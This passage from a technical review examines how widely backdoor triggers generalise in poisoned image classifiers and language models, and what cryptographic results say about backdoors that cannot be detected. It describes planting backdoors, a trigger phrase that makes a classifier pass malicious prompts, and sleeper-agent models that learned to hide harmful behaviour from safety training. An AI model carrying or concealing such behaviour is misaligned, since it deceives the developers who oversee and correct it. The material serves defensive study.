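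The evidence for separate modes comes from t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. It can show gaps that aren't in the data. The transitional patterns also suggest that the checkerboard and its inverse may belong to one connected region. The plots are therefore good evidence that quite different patches work, but weaker evidence that the region is disconnected.

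Repairing the networks indirectly tested whether MESA had covered the planted trigger. Qiao and colleagues retrained each network on correctly labelled images stamped with newly generated patches. With β = 0.9, the planted trigger's success rate fell to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining on the planted trigger, which a real defender would not have, left the rate at 2.4% on average. Retraining on a single recovered patch was much less reliable and could leave the rate as high as 51.4%. Ten repeats on the same network could give very different results, as one would expect if each search ended in a different part of a wide region.

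This test compared retraining on many different patches with retraining on only one, so it does not separate the benefit of an accurate map from the benefit of variety. Varied patches might help a network ignore the planted one even if they covered the trigger region badly. A harder test would have used equally varied patches chosen by a cruder method as the comparison.

The settings also influence how wide a region looks. With α = 0, the generator produced only a few distinct patches. With α = 10, its patches varied so widely that many no longer worked. Qiao and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and picked the thresholds, β, by hand. They warn that a badly chosen β can make the modelled set too sparse or too narrow to include the planted trigger. All three thresholds kept the planted trigger's success rate below 9.1% after the repair, so the main result does not depend on a single choice of threshold.

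A more serious limit is that the triggers were small. A 3×3 patch covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and MESA was given the planted trigger's size and shape. Further tests with random colours, some on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, gave similar or slightly better repairs, but they used patches of the same size.

### Larger patches and photographs

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tested the idea on ImageNet photographs with 30×30 patches, each containing 2,700 colour values. They asked whether someone with the network but without the planted trigger or the training data could build a trigger that works as well as the attacker's.

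Sun and colleagues start with adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a network. The alterations usually look like noise if the network is an ordinary one, so they first smooth the network. They add random noise to many copies of an image, clean each copy with a denoising network and take the most common classification. Alterations have to form visible features to mislead a smoothed network. For backdoored networks, these features often included dense blotches of colour. When Sun and colleagues planted triggers of various colours, the blotches mostly matched the triggers' colours.

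A person then turns a blotch into a new trigger, either by painting a 30×30 block in one of its colours or by cropping a 30×30 piece of the altered image. The table compares the results with the planted trigger, a grid of random colours. The three attacks are BadNets, hidden-trigger poisoning and clean-label poisoning. In the last two, the poisoned training images carry labels that look correct. The binary networks distinguish two classes, and the others distinguish five. The last column is for crops taken at random from the same altered images.

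| Attack and network | Planted trigger | Sun and colleagues | MESA | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, binary | 91.60% | 98.80% | 65.29% | 20.39% |
| BadNets, five classes | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| Hidden-trigger, binary | 94.00% | 99.80% | 54.92% | 14.93% |
| Hidden-trigger, five classes | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| Clean-label, binary | 90.00% | 93.80% | 35.90% | 8.23% |
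| Clean-label, five classes | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

In all six networks, the hand-made triggers outperformed the planted one and looked very different from it. In another network, the planted trigger was a black-and-white pattern meant to blend in with photographs of pandas. There were no obvious blotches to work from, but two noisy crops succeeded on 88.60% and 83.00% of images, compared with 75.80% for the planted trigger.

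MESA did much worse at this size than on 3×3 patches, possibly because its generator had to cover 2,700 dimensions instead of 27. Stronger triggers existed in all of these networks, so MESA's low success rates point to a problem with the method and do not show that the regions were narrow.

The same approach worked on networks that others had backdoored with triggers Sun and colleagues did not know. They tested 20 networks from each of four early TrojAI datasets, leaving out triggers based on photographic filters. The average success rate of their own triggers fell from 98.76% in the simplest dataset to 82.20% in the most complex.

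Sun and colleagues tested whether patches like these could fool any network by applying the procedure to clean ImageNet networks, where the resulting patches caused few errors. They also gave the method to five people with a basic knowledge of machine learning but no experience of backdoors. The triggers these people made succeeded on 97% of images in backdoored TrojAI networks and 6% in clean ones. The 6% figure matters most because it ties the triggers' success to the backdoor. Using people new to backdoors also partly addresses the worry that the results came from the researchers' own skill in choosing patches.

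Some aspects of the experiments may have made the regions look wider than usual. Several of the planted triggers were weak, and a trigger that works on only 59% or 73% of images is easier to beat than one that works on 99%. In the BadNets and hidden-trigger experiments, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The backdoor had to rely on features the network had learned from ordinary photographs, and many different patches may share those features. The test sets were also small, with 50 images for binary networks and 200 for the others.

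Sun and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as a secret backdoor in a poisoned classifier. Their results support this for common patch attacks. They did not test triggers that filter, warp or blend the whole image, and they acknowledge that their method does not directly apply to such triggers.

### Why training might widen a trigger

Qiao and colleagues picture the training data as two clusters in the network's feature space, one of clean images and one of images with the trigger. Training has to separate the clusters, but it does not determine exactly where the boundary between them goes. If the boundary is far from the triggered cluster, many other triggers can fall on the same side.

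The size of a trigger region depends heavily on the learner. Suppose that all clean inputs lie on a horizontal line and the attacker's trigger lifts each one by a height s. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. With plenty of examples along the line, it treats an input as triggered whenever the lift exceeds s/2, so lifts of 0.6s, 2s and 10s all work. Another classifier might respond only to lifts between 0.99s and 1.01s. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the view that regions are wide depends on neural networks behaving more like the first classifier than the second.

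Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove theorems about this kind of setting in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, but they answer a different question. They treat a trigger as a fixed shift η added to an input and ask which shifts an attacker can plant successfully. They count an attack as successful if, as the number of training examples n grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error.

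They find that a shift of a given length works best in the direction in which clean data vary least. They test this on two classes of points in a plane, with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A shift of length 3 is 1.7 standard deviations horizontally but 4.2 vertically. The vertical shift therefore separates triggered points from clean ones much better, and it gave the lowest error on triggered inputs.

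The required length depends on n. If the clean data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along the shift, the overlap between clean and triggered data falls roughly like exp(−s²/2σ²), where s is the length of the shift. The clean model's error falls like a power of 1/n. For the overlap to fall as fast, s² must grow in proportion to ln n. Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that, in the best direction, the attack succeeds when s² is above one constant times ln n and fails when it is below a smaller constant times ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore multiplies the required length by only about 1.4. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, as in the example of the horizontal line, a shift of any length in that direction succeeds.

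The theorem behind this last result assumes that the attacker trains and tests with the same shift, so it does not prove that trigger regions are very large. It shows that he could plant a lift of s or a lift of 2s, but not that a model trained on one will respond to the other. The nearest-neighbour classifier and the narrow one above both satisfy its conclusion for the planted lift, although their trigger regions have very different widths. The theorem does support the first half of the argument, that successful triggers tend to put images where there are few clean data to constrain the boundary.

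*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests where the boundary lies in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square as the trigger. The experiment measures the average shift that the trigger causes in an image's features, then moves the features of clean images by varying multiples of that shift. The average probability of the target class was about 7% with no shift, about 90% at 0.6 times the full shift, and nearly 100% from the full shift up to 1.5 times. The network switched to the target class roughly midway between clean and triggered images and kept responding beyond the planted trigger, much like the nearest-neighbour classifier. However, the experiment covers only one direction in feature space, and some of these feature vectors may not be producible by any patch.

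### Tests since 2025

The same paper also searches for alternative triggers in pixels, altering an image so that the network outputs the target class and the features move in the backdoor's direction. The paper then repairs CIFAR-10 networks with two published methods and searches again. After one method, the planted triggers had success rates of 8% to 10%, but the search still succeeded on 63% to 85% of images. After the other, the planted triggers had success rates of 9% to 21%, and the search succeeded on 74% to 87% of images.

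The paper takes this as evidence that the backdoor survives, but the search computes a separate alteration for each image. The altered images are adversarial examples, which exist for almost any ordinary network. A standard adversarial attack that made no use of the backdoor's direction reached 98% on the BadNets network for CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most eight brightness levels. Showing that the backdoor makes such alterations easier to find would require running the same search on clean networks. The paper instead tests clean networks with the planted triggers, which had almost no effect there. It leaves to future work the search for a trigger in the usual sense, a single alteration that works across many images.

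The paper also claims to prove that alternative triggers are inevitable. It argues that a network compresses many inputs into few features, so there must be several ways to produce the same shift. The network it uses reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so many images must share nearly the same features. But that does not show how many fixed patches work across a whole test set, or how much they differ from the planted one.

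Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, ran a more direct and larger test. They poisoned a network with one trigger, then measured how often a family of new triggers, not used in training, succeeded. Each new trigger is a faint pattern that has to work when added to many different images. The experiments covered five datasets, including the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and five architectures, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the new triggers succeeded on average on 97.0% to 99.9% of ImageNet images, depending on the architecture. Across all 75 combinations of dataset, architecture and poison rate, the average success rate never fell below 90.0%.

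Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that one trigger can open a wide region in a large, modern network. They vary the planted trigger within a limited set of directions. In a CIFAR-10 network where the planted trigger succeeded on 99.5% of images, random changes in these directions gave an average success rate of 75.0%. Triggers chosen to produce similar features reached 93.5%. Changes in other directions gave a success rate of 10.1%, which is close to chance with ten classes. If the changes were equally large in both cases, the region extends a long way in some directions and hardly at all in others. Such a region could still fill a negligible share of trigger space.

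Feng and colleagues deliberately designed their trigger to have a wide region, which limits what their results show about ordinary backdoors. They also used a separate network to design the family of triggers to produce features typical of the target class, and some of these patterns might also work on a clean network. When they tested earlier attacks on unseen variants of each attack's trigger, most lost more of their success than the new attack did. Ordinary poisoning therefore does not reliably produce regions this wide.

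The choice of trigger seems to affect the size of the trigger region in language models too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted with a citation as its trigger also responded to similar citations, while a backdoor planted with a different text trigger, using the same model family and training procedure, responded almost only to close variants of that trigger.

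## The view that width is a by-product of training

Zhu and colleagues accept that ordinary attacks produce wide trigger regions, but they found no evidence that a backdoor must tolerate large changes to its trigger in order to succeed. They regard this tolerance as a by-product of the triggers attackers choose and the data they train on.

On this view, the width of a region depends on how easily the network can recognise the trigger and how tightly the training data constrain its response to similar patterns. The same trigger should therefore have a wider or narrower region depending on the training data. Some working backdoors should also have narrow regions, which would not exist if every backdoor inherently had a wide one.

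### Easy features and missing examples

A planted trigger is usually much simpler than the objects a network classifies. A white square looks the same in every poisoned image, while dogs differ in breed, pose and lighting. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoored networks often tolerated more noise on the trigger than on the features they used for their main task.

In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) attribute this tolerance to attackers wanting a trigger that works every time. Attackers therefore choose a strong feature, such as a block of random pixels, that a network learns easily and still recognises under noise. This brings the success rate close to 100%, but it also means that many altered versions of the trigger, called fuzzy triggers, activate the backdoor.

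Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, provide some evidence on how easily networks learn different triggers. They trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers with patches of various sizes, positions and colours, and found that patch size affected the attack more than the share of poisoned images did. But they varied the trigger from one network to the next, so their results do not show how far any one network generalises from the trigger it was trained on.

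Missing examples matter because the training data usually fit more than one rule. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives a clear example, in which the task was to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. In the poisoned examples, this phrase came before a malicious prompt labelled "harmless". A model could fit these examples by responding to the exact phrase, to any RFC citation, to any technical citation with a section number, or just to the word "per".

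After training with 50 poisoned examples, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters let through 96% of malicious prompts that began with an RFC citation it had not seen in training. Citations of other technical authorities in the same form worked only 17% of the time. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, poisoned with the same phrase, learned a different rule. Almost any opening that started with a lower-case "per" triggered it, with a success rate of 90%, against 5% for other openings. Both rules fitted the poisoned examples, so the difference must have come from the models.

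Training the Qwen model on more poisoned examples did not make its backdoor more specific to the planted phrase. With 20 examples, the phrase triggered the backdoor on 53% of prompts and new RFC citations did so on 26%. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. All the poisoned examples contained the same phrase, so adding more strengthened the backdoor without ruling out the broader rule. Each figure comes from a single model, though, and at around 20 examples the phrase's success rate varied considerably between training runs.

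### Radius, exclusivity and volume

Testing whether width depends on training requires a measure of width. Zhu and colleagues use the trigger effective radius. For one image carrying the trigger, this is the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that makes the network stop predicting the target class. Geometrically, it is the distance from the planted trigger to the nearest edge of the region. They average it over many images to get a figure for the whole backdoor. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, they found that backdoors with a larger radius were generally easier to detect.

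Qiu and colleagues look at the farthest edge instead. They search for δ_max, the largest change to the trigger that still leaves the backdoor active, and compare it with δ_b, the largest change that is possible at all. The latter moves every pixel value to whichever end of its range is farther away, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a value of 0.3 would rise to 1. For a trigger with N pixels and values between t_min and t_max, they define

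exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min)·√N),

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of a change. The score is 0 if the backdoor survives even the largest possible change, and it approaches 1 if the backdoor survives only tiny ones. Qiu and colleagues calculate the score separately for each of 100 images and take the average.

The score depends strongly on the exponent, which is √36 = 6 for a 36-pixel patch with values from 0 to 1. With that exponent, a backdoor that tolerates 90% of the largest possible change scores 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, and one that tolerates 50% scores 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.98, so most of the scale covers backdoors that tolerate very large changes. For a nine-pixel patch the exponent is 3, and a backdoor that tolerates 90% of the largest change scores only 0.27. Scores are therefore comparable only between triggers with the same number of pixels and the same range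 of values.

Volume is the share of trigger space that working triggers fill, and its logarithm is the entropy that MESA's generator would reach if it covered that region evenly. Suppose working triggers cover 80% of the range of each pixel value. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values, so they fill 0.8²⁷ = 0.24% of the space. For a 36-pixel colour patch, which has 108 values, the share falls to 0.8¹⁰⁸, or about 3 in 10¹¹, and someone trying patches at random would need about 30 billion attempts, on average, to find one that works.

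Radius, exclusivity and volume can rank the same regions in different orders. Suppose that the planted trigger is a plain grey 6×6 patch with all 108 values at 0.5, and that its trigger region has one of these shapes:

- A box, in which every value can move up or down by as much as 0.4.
- A slab, in which one value can move by only 0.01 and the other 107 can take any value.
- A rod, which contains every plain shade from black to white but no patch in which two values differ by more than 0.02.

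If the region is the same for every image, the measures come out as follows.

| Shape | Effective radius | Exclusivity | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.4 | 0.74 | 3 in 10¹¹ |
| Slab | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2% |
| Rod | 0.014 | 0 | 2 in 10¹⁸⁰ |

The box is the widest by radius, because the slab and the rod both have an edge very close to the planted trigger. The slab is the widest by volume, with more than 500 million times the volume of the box. The rod is the widest by exclusivity. It is thin in almost every direction and contains practically none of the possible patches, but its exclusivity is 0 because it is very long in one direction and reaches a pure white patch.

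A trigger can also have a small radius and still tolerate most random changes. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* assumes that most small changes leave a trigger working, though a few may stop it, and argues that this combination is not exceptional in a space with many dimensions. For example, suppose that a trigger with 108 values stops working only when it moves by a distance r in one particular direction, so its effective radius is r. A random change of length 5r is spread over all 108 dimensions and typically moves the trigger only about 0.5r in that direction. About 98% of such changes leave the trigger working.

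Measurements of both radius and exclusivity depend on how well the search works. The radius is the size of the smallest change that stops the trigger, so an imperfect search can only overestimate it. Such a search can also only underestimate the largest change that the backdoor survives, which makes the backdoor look more exclusive than it is.

### What an ordinary patch tolerates

Qiu and colleagues measured the exclusivity of an ordinary backdoor whose trigger was a 6×6 block of random pixels. It scored 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. A score this low, averaged over 100 images, implies that the backdoor still responded on practically all of them when every value in the patch had moved to the far end of its range. Only one patch is that far from the planted trigger, so the same patch worked on practically all of the images. This fits the earlier finding by Qiao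 and colleagues that a network with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverse checkerboard.

A backdoor can score 0.00% even if most patches don't work, as the rod in the example above does. Some ordinary patch backdoors also score higher than this. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, the same kind of trigger scored 34%. With an exponent of 6, that corresponds to tolerating about 93% of the largest possible change, so even this backdoor still worked after changes that would make the patch look completely different.

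Three other attacks had scores between 1% and 23% on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The lowest scores came from a trigger that blends a faint cartoon picture into the whole image, and the higher ones came from attacks that create a different trigger for each image. These triggers differ in how many pixels they cover and in their ranges of values, so the differences in score may partly reflect the exponent.

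The exclusivity score depends heavily on the search used. For the ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the full search found that the backdoor survived a change of length 7.76. (Lengths above 6 are possible because this calculation must count the three colour channels separately.) A simpler search, which did not steer the patch towards the far end of its range, found changes only up to 5.13. If 7.76 is the largest possible change, as the score of 0.00% implies, the simpler search would have given the same backdoor an exclusivity of over 90%.

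The search also fits a separate change to each image, so some of the fuzzy triggers it finds may be adversarial examples that have little to do with the backdoor. This problem matters more for the intermediate scores than for the 0.00% results, where the same patch worked on almost every image.

### Moving or recolouring the trigger

The effective radius and exclusivity are both measured with the trigger in its original place. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of moving it. They backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers using a 3×3 black-and-grey square, always at the same position, and then stamped it elsewhere on test images. A shift of two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

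A 3×3 patch can occupy 30 × 30 = 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. If a trigger planted in the corner works only within two pixels of its original position in each direction, it works at nine of them, or 1%. The distance between two triggers, however, depends on how they are described. A shift of three pixels looks small to a person, but the old and new masks have no pixels in common.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, applied changes to the whole image instead. Mirroring a stamped image, which also moves the patch to the other side, reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1%. Shrinking the image by four pixels and randomly padding it back to full size reduced the rate to below 2%, while shrinking it by only two pixels reduced it to between 15% and 23%. Another attack in the same experiments used a symmetrical trigger, which mirroring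 barely alters, and still succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, so the drop for the patch was not a general effect of mirroring.

They then trained new networks, randomly mirroring and shrinking the poisoned images. The patch now succeeded on 100% of images under each of these changes, in both architectures they tested. This is good evidence that width depends on the training data, because the dataset, the architectures and the patch were the same as before. The random positions that Qiao and colleagues used may likewise have widened the regions they found.

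The same difference appeared when Li and colleagues printed some of the stamped images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, while the backdoor trained on varied examples sent all of them to the target class. The test was small, but it helps explain why Gu and colleagues' Post-it note worked on a real stop sign. Road signs appear at many sizes and positions in photographs, so their detector had probably learned the pasted square under varied conditions.

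The grey pixels in the trigger square had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. When Li and colleagues lowered this value on test images, the success rate fell sharply, but raising it made little difference. The planted trigger therefore lay near the darker edge of its region, which extended much further towards brighter values.

Attackers can exploit this lopsidedness. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) plants a faint version of a pattern in the training images, so that people are less likely to notice it, and then uses the fully visible pattern on test images to raise the success rate. The feature-space experiment described earlier also suggests this lopsidedness, since the network kept responding at 1.5 times the shift its trigger normally caused.

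The regions of ordinary patch triggers thus seem to be thin in some directions and long in others, and radius, exclusivity and volume are most likely to conflict for regions of this shape. It is unclear what determines these directions. Feng and colleagues describe the conditions under which a network generalises to a broader range of triggers as "insufficiently understood".

### How narrow a working backdoor can be

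Zhu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues have each produced backdoors that have much narrower trigger regions but still respond to the exact trigger. Many inversion methods do much worse against these backdoors. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the narrower patch backdoors had exclusivity scores of 84% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, compared with 0.00% for the ordinary patch backdoor. The exact trigger succeeded on at least 99.98% of images, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean network's.

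These results are strong evidence against the idea that a backdoor must have a wide region to work well. They are consistent with the experiments in which ordinary poisoning produced wide regions, because those experiments only show what usually happens.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the largest change that the backdoor survived fell from 7.76 to 6.68 in one version and 6.36 in another, a drop of 14% to 18%. Because of the exponent in the exclusivity formula, the exclusivity score rose from 0.00% to about 85%. The share of fuzzy triggers that disappeared could be much smaller or much larger than 85%, since neither the score nor the largest change determines the volume of the trigger region.

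Even the ranking of the backdoors by width can depend on the search used. The simpler search found that the ordinary backdoor survived a change of 5.13 and the narrower ones survived changes of 6.19 and 6.09. By these figures alone, the ordinary backdoor would seem to have the narrowest region. The full search is more credible because it found larger surviving changes for all three, but it might still have missed some.

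Narrowing also had less effect on some kinds of trigger. Exclusivity for the blended cartoon picture reached only 16% to 24% on the two smaller datasets. On TinyImageNet, exclusivity for the patch backdoor rose from 34% to between 67% and 72%.

The narrower backdoors still tolerated a fair amount of random noise. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to CIFAR-10 images, the exact trigger's success rate in one of these networks fell from 99.98% to 90.54%. The network's accuracy on images without the trigger fell much further, from 94.85% to 69.79%. So the trigger region was narrower than an ordinary backdoor's, but it was not an isolated point.

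An attacker may still prefer a wide region, for digital triggers as well as physical ones, because a digital image may be compressed or resized before it reaches the network. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, any backdoor meant for realistic conditions should tolerate such changes.

A backdoor in a language model can become more exact without anyone intending it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then pursue a harmful aim. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model not to show it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better,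 so that they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

The view that width is a by-product offers a simple explanation. If the inputs used in adversarial training do not contain the real trigger, a model can satisfy the training equally well by giving up the behaviour altogether or by showing it only when the real trigger is present. In the second case, the trigger region shrinks but the planted trigger still works, and developers who test the model without the trigger will think they have removed the backdoor. However, the survey describes this as happening in some instances and does not report how much narrower the regions became.

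In other experiments on language models, backdoors could be fairly exact from the start. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. For each poisoned example, the training data included another harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The models usually still refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, across different amounts of clean and poisoned data.

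*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports almost the opposite. In its backdoored models, words chosen as alternatives to the original trigger also led to harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made very little difference. The two sets of experiments used different attacks and chose their substitute triggers differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Fine-tuning can also weaken a chatbot's refusals in general, so a harmful answer after an alternative word is evidence of a wide trigger region only if the model refuses the same request without that word.

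## The view that some triggers cannot be found by any efficient search

A narrower trigger region makes a search harder, but a better optimiser might still succeed. Cryptography supports the stronger claim that a model can have an enormous number of working triggers even though no efficient algorithm can find one. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Like encryption, the claim relies on the assumption that some problems take impossibly long to solve without a secret key.

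In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it alter a few details of any application so that the model approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues ask what the bank can discover without the key.

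### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantee depends on the type of model and on what the bank can inspect.

| Model | What the observer has | Assumption | What no efficient observer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Random Fourier feature classifier | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
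| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | All weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard | Tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The lattice assumption is that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can find approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. The planted clique problem is to detect a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random network.

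The guarantee for arbitrary classifiers comes from digital signatures. A signature is a string that anyone can check, but that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. In the backdoored model, an input is a trigger if one part of it is a valid signature for the rest, so finding a trigger without the key would mean forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but they still cannot find an input that activates it, even after seeing other people's triggers.

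For the other two models, by contrast, the guarantee is that someone who has all the weights cannot detect that a backdoor exists. But the trigger is a single fixed change that the attacker adds to every input, so one example is enough to reveal it.

Hiding a backdoor also does not necessarily make every effective trigger hard to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the random Fourier feature model, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who planted the backdoor. This is consistent with the theorem because, if no efficient test can separate backdoored models from clean ones, the same search must do equally well on a clean model. An inspector who ran it would have a working trigger but no evidence of a backdoor.

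### Why gradients do not help

Gradient search works on ordinary patch backdoors because a partly correct trigger often partly works. If getting one more pixel right raises the target class's score, the search can improve the patch step by step. When a backdoor checks for a valid 256-bit signature, one wrong bit leads to rejection just as 128 wrong bits do. The success rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, so its gradient is also zero there and can't guide the search.

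Because a network's output is continuous, it must have some slope close to each trigger, but that slope can be confined to a region so small that a search would need almost the whole trigger to reach it.

Following gradients through the separate steps of the signature check, where intermediate values do change with the input, would not help someone with the weights either. Any efficient method that used those values to find a trigger would also be an efficient way to forge signatures, which the assumption rules out. The same argument rules out every other efficient search, whether or not it uses gradients.

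### Small, scattered and hard to locate

A small trigger region, meaning one whose members make up a tiny share of all candidates, is not necessarily hard to find. The box-shaped region in the earlier example filled only about 3 parts in 10¹¹ of trigger space, but a gradient search could reach it easily if scores rose steadily towards it.

A trigger region is scattered if it consists of many separate pieces. Scattering can even help a search, because more starting points will be close to one of the pieces.

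A region is hard to locate if no efficient algorithm can find any of its members. Such a region must be small by volume, because if one candidate in a million worked, random guessing would find one after about a million attempts. But whether a small region is hard to locate depends on both its shape and what the searcher can learn from the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that uses a checksum instead of a signature. An input is a trigger if it meets n yes-or-no conditions. They prove that a given input meets all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the random choice of checksum, but that any input can be turned into a trigger by changing at most n of its values.

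Suppose that each input has 3,072 bits and n is 256. About one input in 10⁷⁷ is a trigger, but there are still 2²⁸¹⁶ triggers, or about 10⁸⁴⁸, and every input is within 256 bit changes of one. Someone who can read the weights can work out the conditions from them and produce triggers at will.

When a backdoor uses digital signatures, triggers are again very rare, though every input has one nearby. Producing one requires the secret key, because the weights contain only enough information to recognise a trigger.

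A hard-to-locate trigger can also tolerate changes. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a defence that averages the model's output over many noisy copies of an input. This cancels the effect of any sufficiently small alteration, so the defender doesn't need to find the trigger. They note that an attacker could use error-correcting codes to make a trigger survive noise, provided the noise is much smaller than the alteration the trigger makes to the input. Each trigger would then have a ball of working variants around it, and finding any of them would still require forging a signature. A large effective radius therefore does not guarantee that a search will succeed, and the narrowed regions described earlier are not necessarily hard to locate in the cryptographic sense.

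### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

If inspecting a model cannot reveal its triggers, a defender might still recognise one when it arrives as an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
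2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. ε caps the size of the trigger region, measured here as a share of whole inputs rather than patches.

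Choosing the trigger x* at random prevents an attack that no defender could beat. If the attacker knew x* from the start, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at a single random point, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

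For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is.

A smaller trigger region makes the defender's task easier, although it usually makes trigger inversion harder. To check an input, the defender draws a batch of inputs, labels them with the function under inspection and learns a new function from those labels. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the batch will probably contain none of them, so the new function will tend to give the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the input being checked if most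 of the new functions disagree with the inspected function on it.

If ε is one in a million, a batch of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor affects. At this ε, the proof guarantees the defender a winning probability of about 98.5% if d is 1,000, but guarantees nothing if d is a million. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee for a large network would require an extremely small ε.

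This defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists, for small enough ε, whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also show that the reverse can fail in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same random function. Defence can be much faster than learning. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the tests along the input's path through the tree. An unusually long path suggests that someone has added a special case.

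The negative result applies to polynomial-size circuits, which include essentially any practical computation. It assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The backdoored function in the proof differs from the original on a single input, and the defender fails even when given that input, which is a stronger limit than being unable to find a trigger.

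### How far the guarantees reach in modern networks

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the full weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why this guarantee is hard to extend. The known distribution defines precisely what a clean model looks like, and nobody has such a description of the weights that ordinary training produces in a deep network.

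One way around this is to change what counts as an honest model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that if the honest procedure is any training method followed by obfuscation, backdoors can be undetectable even to someone with all the weights. But almost nobody obfuscates networks after training them, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as far from practical.

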